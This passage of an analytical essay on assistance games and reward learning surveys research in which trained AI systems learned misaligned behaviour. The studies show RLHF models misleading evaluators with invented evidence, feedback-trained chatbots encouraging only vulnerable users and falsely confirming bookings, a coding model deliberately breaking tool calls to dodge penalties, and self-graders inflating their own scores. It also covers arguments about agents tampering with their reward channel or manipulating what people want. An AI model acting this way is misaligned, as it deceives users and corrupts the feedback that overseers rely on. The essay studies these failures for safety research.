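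In a third example, which has no payoffs, someone can't solve a puzzle without a hint. An assistant that assumes optimal play takes their giving up as a sign that they don't care about the puzzle, so it never offers a hint that has any drawback. Taylor's agent might do better, because it would foresee that the person would solve the puzzle with a hint, take this as proof that they wanted to, and offer the hint if the value of a solution outweighed the drawback. An agent that steers its learning will sometimes steer it towards the truth by luck.

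In the 2016 thread, orthonormal reported that the CIRL researchers knew that a naive version goes wrong with irrational people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was planning to have the assistant consider hypotheses about a person's reward and psychology together. Such an assistant would again predict and learn with a single model, but its hypotheses would still need to include the right psychology.

### A resemblance in the training of language models

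Nobody has deployed Taylor's agent, but the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles it. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model is like Q in that it estimates how good an answer is, and the language model is like P in that trial and error adapts it to whatever actually brings a high score. The reward model's estimates don't account for the fact that training has selected the answers it now scores.

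This is only an analogy, because a reward model produces a score, not a posterior over what someone wants, and a language model can learn to please people without explicitly predicting them. Training also reinforces a high score whether or not the score is evidence of anything, so approval is partly the goal itself. Emmons and colleagues note that this kind of training can count as a method of solving assistance games, but they describe the experiments in which it taught models to mislead people as mainly about misaligned systems that deceive for their own goals. The experiments therefore show what can happen when training optimises against a fixed reading of human approval, but they don't test an assistant that reasons about θ.

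Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) magnifies an error in the reward. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by a weight e^(λr(y)), where r(y) is the learned reward and λ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They prove that sycophancy on a given prompt rises exactly when the average weight is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

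For example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Training with λ = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and training with λ = 3 raises it to 83%, even though the reward model's error is the same size in both cases. If the original model never agreed with the belief, training would change nothing, because reweighting can't create answers the model never gives. Taylor's agent has no such limit, since it considers every available action.

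Shapira and colleagues trace the error to raters who favour answers that match the user's stance. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it while changing the trained model as little as possible.

### Answers that mislead human evaluators

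Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator accepts it, and the automatic score used in training, which imitates the evaluator. They trained two small language models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. Then 35 people had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which outputs came from a trained model.

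| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | up 18.3 percentage points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

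Correctness barely changed. The models that answered questions learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the one that wrote programs learned to produce less readable code that was partly wrong but passed the evaluators' own tests. To measure how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder set of problems doesn't explain the increase. After training, an evaluator's yes was weaker evidence of a correct answer, as it would be if an assistant switched from the neutral question to a leading one.

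The rewards were ordinary and not designed to encourage deception. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but people who rate chatbot answers in practice are often in a hurry too.

### Training on the reactions of users

A chatbot trained on its own users' reactions, unlike one trained on paid evaluators' ratings, can also learn which users are easy to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had safety training and trained it further on about 128,000 opening situations, covering therapy-like conversations, ticket booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. Other language models rated the replies as users would. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth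 of conversations as having earned a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The trained model encouraged users who wanted to drink or steal. When the booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, or asked whether they really wanted to make the trip. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This result is the closest to Taylor's agent, because training had adapted the model's behaviour to differences between users, while the reward counted every user's thumbs-up equally.

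Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, although the model did better on standard safety tests. In the booking task, using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails. They built situations in which misleading the user was rewarded, so the experiment shows that training can produce such strategies but doesn't measure how often real users would reward them.

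Targeting depends on whether the model can tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to simulated users, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0 to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using the community's verdict as the standard.

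Before training, the model told 34% of the posters who were at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without any validation-seeking users left this at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points, and explicitly asking for honesty barely protected posters from this. The model became more willing to side with posters in general, since it also cleared more of those who weren't at fault, and its verdicts distinguished the two groups as well as before.

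When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead learned to treat users differently according to that goal. It took the side of validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. A verdict that depends on the user's wishes is not evidence of who was to blame. These figures come from one main model and one kind of simulated user, but they are good evidence of cause and effect in that setting because the researchers changed only the mix of users.

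Approval and deception don't always rise together in experiments of this kind. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts preferred by simulated audiences. Real people also preferred one model's sales pitches after training to those it wrote before, in 520 of 925 comparisons. That model's rate of misrepresenting products rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, and false information in its social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In the other model's posts, false information rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. That second model also misrepresented products more often after training but sold almost no more of them, so the approval didn't always come from deception.

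Reports from deployed systems are less controlled, but they involve real users. After an update on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, OpenAI disclosed that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company judged that its changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

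The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two ways the model learned to avoid a bad score. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, and the model learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written.

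Neither trick required the model to change what users believed, so this is weaker evidence of manipulation than the experiments with simulated users. But the second trick shows that a system can learn to ask questions to raise its score, even when it doesn't need the answers. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward. Otherwise, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits.

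## When the true reward is read or defined through observations the assistant can alter

Everything a value-learning assistant knows about θ reaches it through something physical, such as a voice or a microphone, and an assistant that acts in the world can often alter that signal. If θ is a settled fact and the signal is only evidence of it, a corrupted signal can mislead the assistant, but the assistant gains nothing by corrupting it. If the designers define θ as whatever the signal turns out to be, the assistant can gain by changing the signal, even if it understands people perfectly. The two designs are easy to confuse because in both, the assistant starts out not knowing θ and learns it by asking.

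### A fixed reward behind a faulty channel

Suppose the assistant can ask the neutral question about the drug at the bedside or over an intercom. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the intercom is stuck and turns every answer into a yes. Over the intercom, it would hear a yes from 82% of people who want the drug (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) and from 28% of those who don't (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1). Acting on that answer is worth 0.4 × 0.82 × 5 − 0.6 × 0.28 × 5 = 0.8, compared with 1.0 at the bedside. The assistant therefore goes to the bedside, even though it would hear more yeses over the intercom. It has no reason to interfere with what it hears, whereas the assistants that Emmons and colleagues describe sometimes gain by interfering with what the human sees.

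If the assistant has only the intercom, it may still discover the fault. If a person's slips are independent, a working intercom should transmit an occasional no, so a long run of yeses suggests that the intercom is stuck. The assistant's belief that the person wants the drug rises to 0.78 after three yeses but falls back to 0.42 after twenty, when it is 96% sure that the intercom is stuck.

Some faults leave no such trace. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) constructs one for an assistance game with two states, which are easier to picture as rooms A and B. At each step the assistant can go to A, go to B, or let the human decide. In A, the human's choice has no effect on where they go next, so it reveals nothing. In B, the human can try to leave or try to stay. Whenever the assistant lets the human decide in B, it sees the human try to stay, and half the time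 they end up in A anyway. Two hypotheses explain this:

- H1: the human prefers A and tries to leave, which works half the time. The assistant's senses are corrupt in B, so it perceives an attempt to leave as an attempt to stay.
- H2: the human prefers B and tries to stay, which works half the time. The assistant's senses are fine.

Under both hypotheses, the assistant is certain to see an attempt to stay, and the chance of moving to A is 0.5. After n such steps, Bayes' rule gives

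P(H1 | data) / P(H2 | data) = P(H1) / P(H2) × [(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5)]ⁿ = P(H1) / P(H2)

The odds don't change, however long the assistant watches. If it initially thought corruption was the less likely explanation, it will settle in B permanently, which is the worst possible result for the human if H1 is true.

### A motive or a mistake

The 2017 paper reports that safety researchers disagreed about such cases. Some argued that a CIRL agent is not vulnerable, because it uses its senses only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others argued that it is as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it observes only the human's behavior, which is a function of the reward. The example shows that an agent with no incentive to corrupt the evidence can still be badly misled by it.

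Let a third hypothesis, H3, be that the human prefers A and the assistant sees them correctly, and let H1, H2 and H3 have prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The probability that A is the better room is then 0.55. If the assistant watches the human in B and sees an attempt to leave, only H3 fits, so the assistant becomes certain of A. If it sees an attempt to stay, H3 is ruled out and the probability of A falls to 0.10 / 0.55, or 0.18. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely each attempt is to be seen, is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.18, which is 0.55 again. The assistant has a reason to watch, because it will then choose the right room 90% of the time instead of 55%, but it has no reason to prefer seeing one attempt over the other.

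The failure under H1 is therefore a mistake. The paper measures it by worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from what a fully informed agent would achieve, and in that worst case the assistant loses everything. Averaged over its own prior, the assistant does as well as any agent could with the same observations. That average is not very reassuring if the 10% probability it assigns to corruption is too low, because nothing it sees in B can correct that figure.

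The paper nevertheless calls B a "wireheading" state. The term comes from experiments, recounted by Everitt and colleagues, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat. The rats sought the signal itself, whereas the assistant goes to B because it believes the human is better off there, and it would go even if it knew that its senses would stop working on arrival. The paper also grants that trapping a CIRL agent takes a much more elaborate construction than trapping an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

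The trap requires only that the human's behaviour in A reveal nothing about which room they would choose, and that the assistant be able to stay in B. The construction meets the first condition by letting the assistant, but not the human, go from A to B at any time, which looks artificial but isn't essential. The misperception isn't essential either. If something in B, such as a drug or propaganda, made people act against their own preferences, the assistant would see the same behaviour and draw the same conclusion even if it perceived everything correctly. The error would then be in its model of the human.

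### More sources of evidence

The obvious remedy for a faulty channel is to add a second one, and the 2017 paper shows when that is enough. Suppose corruption depends on where the assistant is, not on what it is learning about, and at most q places are corrupt. The assistant can then learn a place's true reward if it can get evidence about that reward from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than 2q different places. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be false, so the majority is right.

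Suppose at most one of two places is corrupt. If the assistant learns in both places that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, it can rely on these values, because any others would require both places to be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes the reward of a place only while it is there. If it reads 0 in the first place and 1 in the second, it can rule out only one of the four possible combinations, in which the first is worth 1 and the second 0. If a corrupt place overstates its own reward, this learner will get no other reading that contradicts it.

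Assistance games fall in between. The human's actions are evidence about the places the human could soon reach, so the assistant may not get enough independent views of each place. In the example of the two rooms, the only evidence comes from B. The paper suggests that two other sources are more promising: stories, which can be told almost anywhere and describe any situation, and careful human evaluations made while the agent is back in the laboratory. It predicts that agents that combine several kinds of evidence will be the safest.

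All this depends on the limit q, which the designers have to assume. Without a limit, the assistant can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every place is corrupt in the same way. Waiting for several sources to agree also fails if B is a whole suite of rooms with the same fault. In the drug example, a nurse's opinion helps only if it doesn't come over the same intercom.

When there is no second channel, the paper proves that treating the reported reward only as evidence of the true reward can be almost useless. In one class of problems with 100 risky states, an agent that does this can have a long-run regret of 0.99 out of 1. An agent does better if it optimises less hard and picks at random from all the states with high readings, instead of the one with the highest reading, because it will probably avoid the few false ones. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and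 high rewards are common enough, its regret is at most about 0.06.

An agent with good evidence about its channel must also use that evidence properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with language models in a game with two options. For four rounds, the reports of what each option pays are accurate. They may then reverse, either because the payouts have swapped or because the reporter has started lying, and the reports are identical in both cases. A reporter that starts lying lies in every later round, so one verified record of what a later round really paid, printed beside the reporter's claim about it, shows which of the two happened.

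Of the larger models, Qwen2.5-72B caught a liar every time and Llama-3.1-70B did so 99.6% of the time. They were much worse at recognising honesty. When nothing had changed, the Qwen model called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time, and the Llama model did so 26% of the time. When the payouts had swapped, the figures were 58% and 48%. Nik Khah's own rules, fixed before the run, discount all of these figures except the 38%. Irrelevant details also affected the answers. The Qwen models answered differently depending on whether the record concerned the fifth round or the sixth.

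These models are older and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current system could work out. The direction of the error is still interesting because an assistant with this bias would be hard to fool but would disregard much of what honest people told it.

### A reward defined as what the person will say

A small change in the definition of θ, however, makes corruption attractive to the assistant. Nobody can observe a want directly, so a designer might define "wants the drug" as "says yes when asked". Giving the drug is then, by definition, worth 5 after a yes and −5 after a no, so the assistant withholds it after a no. Each question therefore scores 5 times the probability of a yes.

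| Question | Probability of a yes | Score if a yes defines the want | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1.00 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Half-leading | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Trick | 0.58 | 2.9 | −2.5 |
| Neutral | 0.44 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Discouraging | 0.32 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The assistant asks the leading question and gives everyone the drug. Unlike the assistants in the last two sections, it has made no error. Its one model of the person is right, and it correctly predicts the yes. The two-model agent scored the leading question at only 2.27 because it still allowed a 27% chance that the yes was wrong. Under the new definition a yes can't be wrong, so a better understanding of people would not change the assistant's choice.

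The proof that the expected posterior equals the prior fails at its last step, which replaces P(θ | π) with P(θ). Here θ is a future event in the game, and its probability is 1 if the assistant plans to ask the leading question and 0.44 if it plans to ask the neutral one. The assistant's beliefs still obey Bayes' rule under any given plan, but it chooses the prior when it chooses the plan. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the question to the answer and from the answer to θ, so there is a directed path from the assistant's decision to the reward, even if the designer labels θ "hidden".

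Armstrong and colleagues show that whether an agent can steer what it learns can depend on whether its reward is defined by a past or a future fact. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. It has to find out what was written, and adding its own note would only destroy the evidence. If it must instead maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the note itself. They also mention an algorithm that earns reward when users enter a secret password correctly, which gives it a reason to tell them the password while nominally asking for it.

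Everitt and colleagues put the reward on the board of a gridworld. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One tile holds the reward for each rock and another holds the reward for each diamond, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The user wants only diamonds, but the tiles start out rewarding rocks instead. Visiting the user's square sets them correctly. The best policy depends on what the designers have told the agent to maximise:

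| What the agent maximises | Its best policy |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward the tiles give at each step | set both tiles to +1 and gather rocks and diamonds |
| The present setting, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | avoid the user and gather rocks |
| The present setting, planning as if it will never change | leave the tiles alone, accept the user's correction and gather diamonds |
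| The reward the user intends, with the correction as evidence | go to the user at once, then gather diamonds |
| The reward the tiles would have given if the agent had only gone to the user and stayed there | predict the correction and gather diamonds |

The fourth agent corresponds to an assistance game, and it behaves well provided it knows the correction is trustworthy. The last agent, like the first, has a reward defined by the tiles, but it gains nothing by stepping on them.

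### Asking what the person would have said

That last design uses a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. In the envelope example, Armstrong and colleagues suggest using the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

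The same method works for any learning rule ρ. The designer picks a default policy, d, and defines the probability of each reward function R in each environment μ as

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

This process assigns to each way the world might be the reward function that ρ would have produced under the default policy. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the process is uninfluenceable. The comparison agent in the gridworld with the two parents had a reward of this kind.

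Suppose the default in the drug example is to ask the neutral question, so that "wants the drug" means "would have said yes to the neutral question". If the assistant asks the neutral question, it learns whether the person wants the drug, and its expected score is 0.44 × 5 = 2.2. If it asks the leading question, it hears a yes but learns nothing about how the person would have answered the neutral one. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.44 × 5 − 0.56 × 5 = −0.6, so it withholds the drug and scores 0. The assistant now prefers the neutral question by 2.2 to 0.

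The true worth of asking the neutral question is still only 1.0. The definition counts every slip in answering that question as what the person really wants, and using a counterfactual doesn't correct this. The definition can also make the assistant turn down a better question. Acting on the answer to the discouraging question is really worth 1.6, but this assistant values that answer only as evidence of what the person would have said to the neutral question. If slips on the two questions are unrelated, a yes to the discouraging question means an 80% chance of a yes to the neutral one, and the assistant scores asking it at 0.32 × (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5) = 0.96.

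A bad default is worse. If the designer chose the leading question as the default, everyone would count as wanting the drug. The assistant would hand it out without asking and score itself at 5, but its true score would be −1, even though its learning process would be uninfluenceable. If the default were to leave the assistant switched off, perhaps nobody would have asked the person anything, and the definition would give no answer.

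The assistant also has to estimate what would have happened, and it can never check that estimate once it has done something else. Everitt and colleagues still see an advantage over assistance games here. In an assistance game, the designers have to supply the human model because the assistant never observes θ. But an assistant can observe what people say when asked a neutral question, and can learn it from experience, provided that the same causes operate in the real world and the imagined one. The calculation may take a lot of computation, but so may the one for an agent that learns the intended reward directly.

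A counterfactual reward can make the assistant ignore real corrections. Suppose the person says yes to the neutral question, then reads a leaflet the assistant gave them and says no. If the default policy doesn't include giving them a leaflet, they would not have said no under that policy, so their no doesn't count. An assistant in an assistance game can also ignore a correction, but only if its model of the human implies that the correction is uninformative.

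A rule about asking a parent also requires definitions of "asking" and "parent", as Armstrong and colleagues point out. They regard supplying these definitions as part of the unsolved problem of connecting symbols to the things they stand for. A default policy of "asking the person" doesn't specify the tone of voice, or whether the assistant may first describe how much better other patients feel. They add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to settle most of these details in advance.

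Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to keep some room for correction. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never be replaced, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can substitute a process that keeps the reward function the agent has at that moment.

### Whether an agent could conclude that the signal is its goal

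In the examples so far, the designers decide whether the reward is a fact about the world or about a signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to work this out from the rewards it receives, and argues that the agent can never tell the two apart. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

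In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as matching either the number on the box or the number in the picture. The two explanations fit equally well as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

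An agent without strong prior convictions should take both explanations seriously, and it can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The expected gain from this test can exceed the reward lost by running it. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of only 1%, and 1,000 steps remain. If that explanation is right, a paper with a 1 on it adds 0.4 at each step, so the expected gain is about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4. Even if the agent gave up a whole step's reward to run the test, it would lose only 0.6.

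An outside observer can predict the test's result. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so the agent will record the number on the paper, which rules out the idea that its reward is the number on the box. From then on, it tries to ensure that the camera always sees a 1. Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently powerful agent would then compete with people for every available source of energy, because more energy can always make the camera slightly more secure. This conclusion needs further assumptions, including that the agent can gain that much power and that it would beat people in a direct contest.

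In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the interviewer asks why the designers can't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that the program would then have actions, observations and a string of text, and that nobody has a clear way to turn these into a rule for choosing actions that would carry out what the text means. Language models weaken this reply because they follow written instructions fairly well, though they learned to do so partly through training on rewards.

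An assistance game avoids the ambiguity by assuming that a person's words are only evidence of θ. The assistant therefore gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the words themselves are what matters, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. This works only if designers can build the assumption into a capable system. If the system must instead learn from experience why a yes matters, the hypotheses "a yes is valuable" and "what a yes usually indicates is valuable" will fit the same records. Cohen and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning among the possible solutions, but they have concerns about it and the other approaches they discuss.

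Another approach is to base the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it sees. In a second gridworld by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. An agent rewarded for the diamonds in its camera image will do this, but an agent rewarded for the diamonds it believes are in the goal area won't, because it knows the pictures aren't real diamonds. The method requires a reward function that can read the agent's beliefs correctly, and observations that sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task.

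A more basic objection is that an agent trained with rewards need not be trying to get reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues this for common training methods that strengthen whatever behaviour preceded a reward without building a model of where rewards come from. An agent trained this way to fetch pizza may come to care about pizza rather than reward. Reward is also fairly abstract and remote from anything the agent directly observes, and people mostly pursue food or company without caring about their brains' reward circuits. An agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to hold up the piece of paper.

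Cohen answers that sufficiently advanced agents will probably need to compare several models of which events lead to reinforcement, because otherwise they would fail at certain tasks. This is plausible for a system that must work out what its users want from sparse feedback. But an agent can know exactly how its reward arises and still not pursue it, so the reply shows only that a capable agent would understand the camera's role in producing its reward, not that it would pursue that reward. The argument is strongest for the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, an explicit planner that chooses actions to maximise predicted reward.

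### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the simplest case of a reward defined by a report that the learner controls. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

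- Control: the model answers, and its reward is an external score for the answer.
- Honest: the model also grades its own answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model grades its own answer, and the grade is the reward.

They first prove that an optimal agent would never choose honest work if another action always yields the maximum reward of 1 and honest work yields at most some r below 1. Choosing honest work at any step loses at least 1 − r, however much the agent values the future. In the Selfgrade condition, the agent has such an action because it can award itself full marks.

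The trained models moved in that direction. When Llama summarised articles under Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. On summaries, self-awarded grades exceeded external scores by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same instructions, so making the grade the reward accounts for the difference of about 0.37. The other 0.55 appeared even when the grade was not the reward. Some of it may be due to ROUGE, the scoring method, which measures overlap with a reference summary and rarely gives even a good summary a score near 1.

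Grade inflation was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. Grades for film reviews were about 0.20 too high under Selfgrade, and there was little or no inflation on reviews or arithmetic under Honest. Under Selfgrade, Mistral inflated its own grades but still got 75% of its sums right, so a model can learn the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

Africa and Ting's results don't contradict *Reward is not the optimization target*, which applies to REINFORCE, the training method they used, among others. Training reinforced high grades because they brought reward, which would happen whether or not the model had any concept of reward. The models also never had to choose between a good summary with a low grade and a bad summary with a high one, a choice that would show what they were pursuing.

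The models weren't inferring anyone's wishes, so the experiment bears on how the reward is defined rather than on assistance games themselves. Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation in these models. Africa and Ting warn that this separation may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

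## When the assistant can change what the person wants

An assistant that counts any yes as wanting the drug can earn its reward from people who still don't want it. Suppose the assistant can instead make people want the drug, perhaps by slipping them small doses until they crave it. They then say yes and mean it. The signal is accurate and the assistant understands people perfectly, but its plan now affects θ itself, so the proof that learning is unbiased no longer applies.

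If the change works on everyone, the value of making it depends on which wants count. Judged by people's original wants, changing those wants and then giving people the drug is worth −1, the same as giving it without asking. Judged by their new wants, it is worth 5. Asking the neutral question and leaving their wants unchanged is worth 1.0 either way. The standard assistance game has only one θ, so it offers no way to choose between the original and new wants.

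### An opening move that selects the reward

Stuart Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes a very small game in which this can happen. The opening move earns no reward and has no effect on the state of the world, so the assistant would normally have no reason to prefer one opening action to another. But one of them, a′, manipulates the human. It could be a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the assistant takes a′, the human goes on to pursue the reward θ′, and otherwise pursues θ. Let I be 1 if the assistant has taken a′ and 0 if it hasn't. Then

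human's policy = I × (best policy for θ′) + (1 − I) × (best policy for θ)

The assistant knows the human well enough to predict the switch, but it knows neither θ nor θ′, so it still has to decide what the human wants.

The assistant could conclude that the human wants θ throughout and that manipulation makes them act against it. To do so, it would need to know which of its own actions distort the human's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. Armstrong remarks that an assistant that could already recognise all its manipulative actions wouldn't have a problem.

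Without that knowledge, no single θ in the standard game generally fits the human's behaviour, because the game's reward depends on the current state and actions, while this human's goal depends on what the assistant did at the start. In practice, the assistant selects the human's reward with its opening move, and it will take a′ if it expects θ′ to be easier to satisfy. This is close to the most trivial biased learner in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an agent whose single action sets its own reward function.

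### A fixed reward that covers both outcomes

There is a formal way to restore the fixed reward. If rewards can depend on the whole history of the game, a single parameter θ″ can describe the human:

R(history; θ″) = I × R(history; θ′) + (1 − I) × R(history; θ)

(The post swaps θ and θ′ here, which doesn't match its formula for the human's policy.) The human now counts as having had the compound reward θ″ all along, with behaviour that rationally signals it. The assistant can't alter θ″, so it counts as learning a fixed fact.

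In the drug example, the compound reward divides people into two kinds. The first kind, 40% of people, want the drug whatever happens. The second kind, the other 60%, want it only if the assistant has changed them. Each person's kind is fixed from the start, and the assistant's expected belief that it is dealing with the first kind stays at 0.4 whatever it does. Its learning therefore meets the earlier proof's definition of unbiased. The assistant still changes everyone and gives them the drug, because this yields a reward of 5 with either kind of person.

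Armstrong objects that the compound reward misdescribes the human, who knows θ and not θ″. He also objects that the assistant still chooses the human's reward in practice, because it compares how much reward it can get under θ and under θ′ and acts on the difference.

His other objection concerns the scale of the two rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant a, or adding a constant b, doesn't change which behaviour is best. A manipulated human's behaviour therefore fits a × R(θ′) + b for any such constants, and the assistant's decision depends on which ones it assumes. In the drug example, giving the drug to a changed person is worth 5a + b. If a is 1 and b is 0, the drug is worth 5, and the assistant changes the person. If a is 0.1 and b is still 0, the drug is worth 0.5, which is less than the 1.0 from asking, so the assistant leaves the person alone. A changed person who always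 chose what was best for them would behave identically in both cases. How often a noisily rational person made mistakes might reveal something about a, but not about b, which adds the same amount to every option.

This freedom suggests a remedy. Designers could choose the constants so that the assistant expects the same amount from both rewards. With a at 1 and b at −4, for instance, changing the person would be worth exactly as much as asking. But the assistant would first have to identify which rewards are compounds, and the algebra doesn't settle that. If θ‴ is the compound with θ and θ′ exchanged, then

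R(θ) = I × R(θ‴) + (1 − I) × R(θ″)

so the original θ is equally a compound of θ″ and θ‴. Preferring simpler rewards might settle the matter, but perhaps in the wrong direction. Armstrong notes that one could model a person forcibly injected with heroin as something that tries to stimulate its opioid receptors, which is much simpler than an actual human.

The human might also be able to solve this by using their first action to tell the assistant which reward to respect. They would have to know that manipulation was possible and be able to express the whole message in that one action.

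One commenter on the post suggested that the standard game may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the state of the world, but the assistant doesn't know θ, so the human's inner state can't be part of what they both see. To represent manipulation, the game would need a separate hidden state for the human and a rule for how actions affect it. Another reader thought the game's assumptions about human self-knowledge and rationality were "pretty minor failings", since an AI can hardly work out what someone wants if they can't do so themselves. A reply called the issue fundamental, and the drug example supports that view, because the person in it knows exactly what they want both before and after the assistant changes it.

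### Making θ part of what actions change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the missing rule for how a person changes. They call their model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of:

- a set of world states s and a set of actions a for the AI;
- a set of cognitive states θ, each of which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences;
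- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state together;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ.

Each reward function can score any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. Someone who doesn't want the drug can therefore have a view about being given it later, when they crave it. To score a whole history, the designer must decide which reward function applies to each step. The decision doesn't matter if one policy is best under every θ the person could reach. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. They assume that the AI knows every reward function and how people move between them, so the ambiguity isn't due to ignorance.

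Their main example is about Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores inaction at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores inaction at −100 and being shown more at 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

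| Preferences that score each step | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
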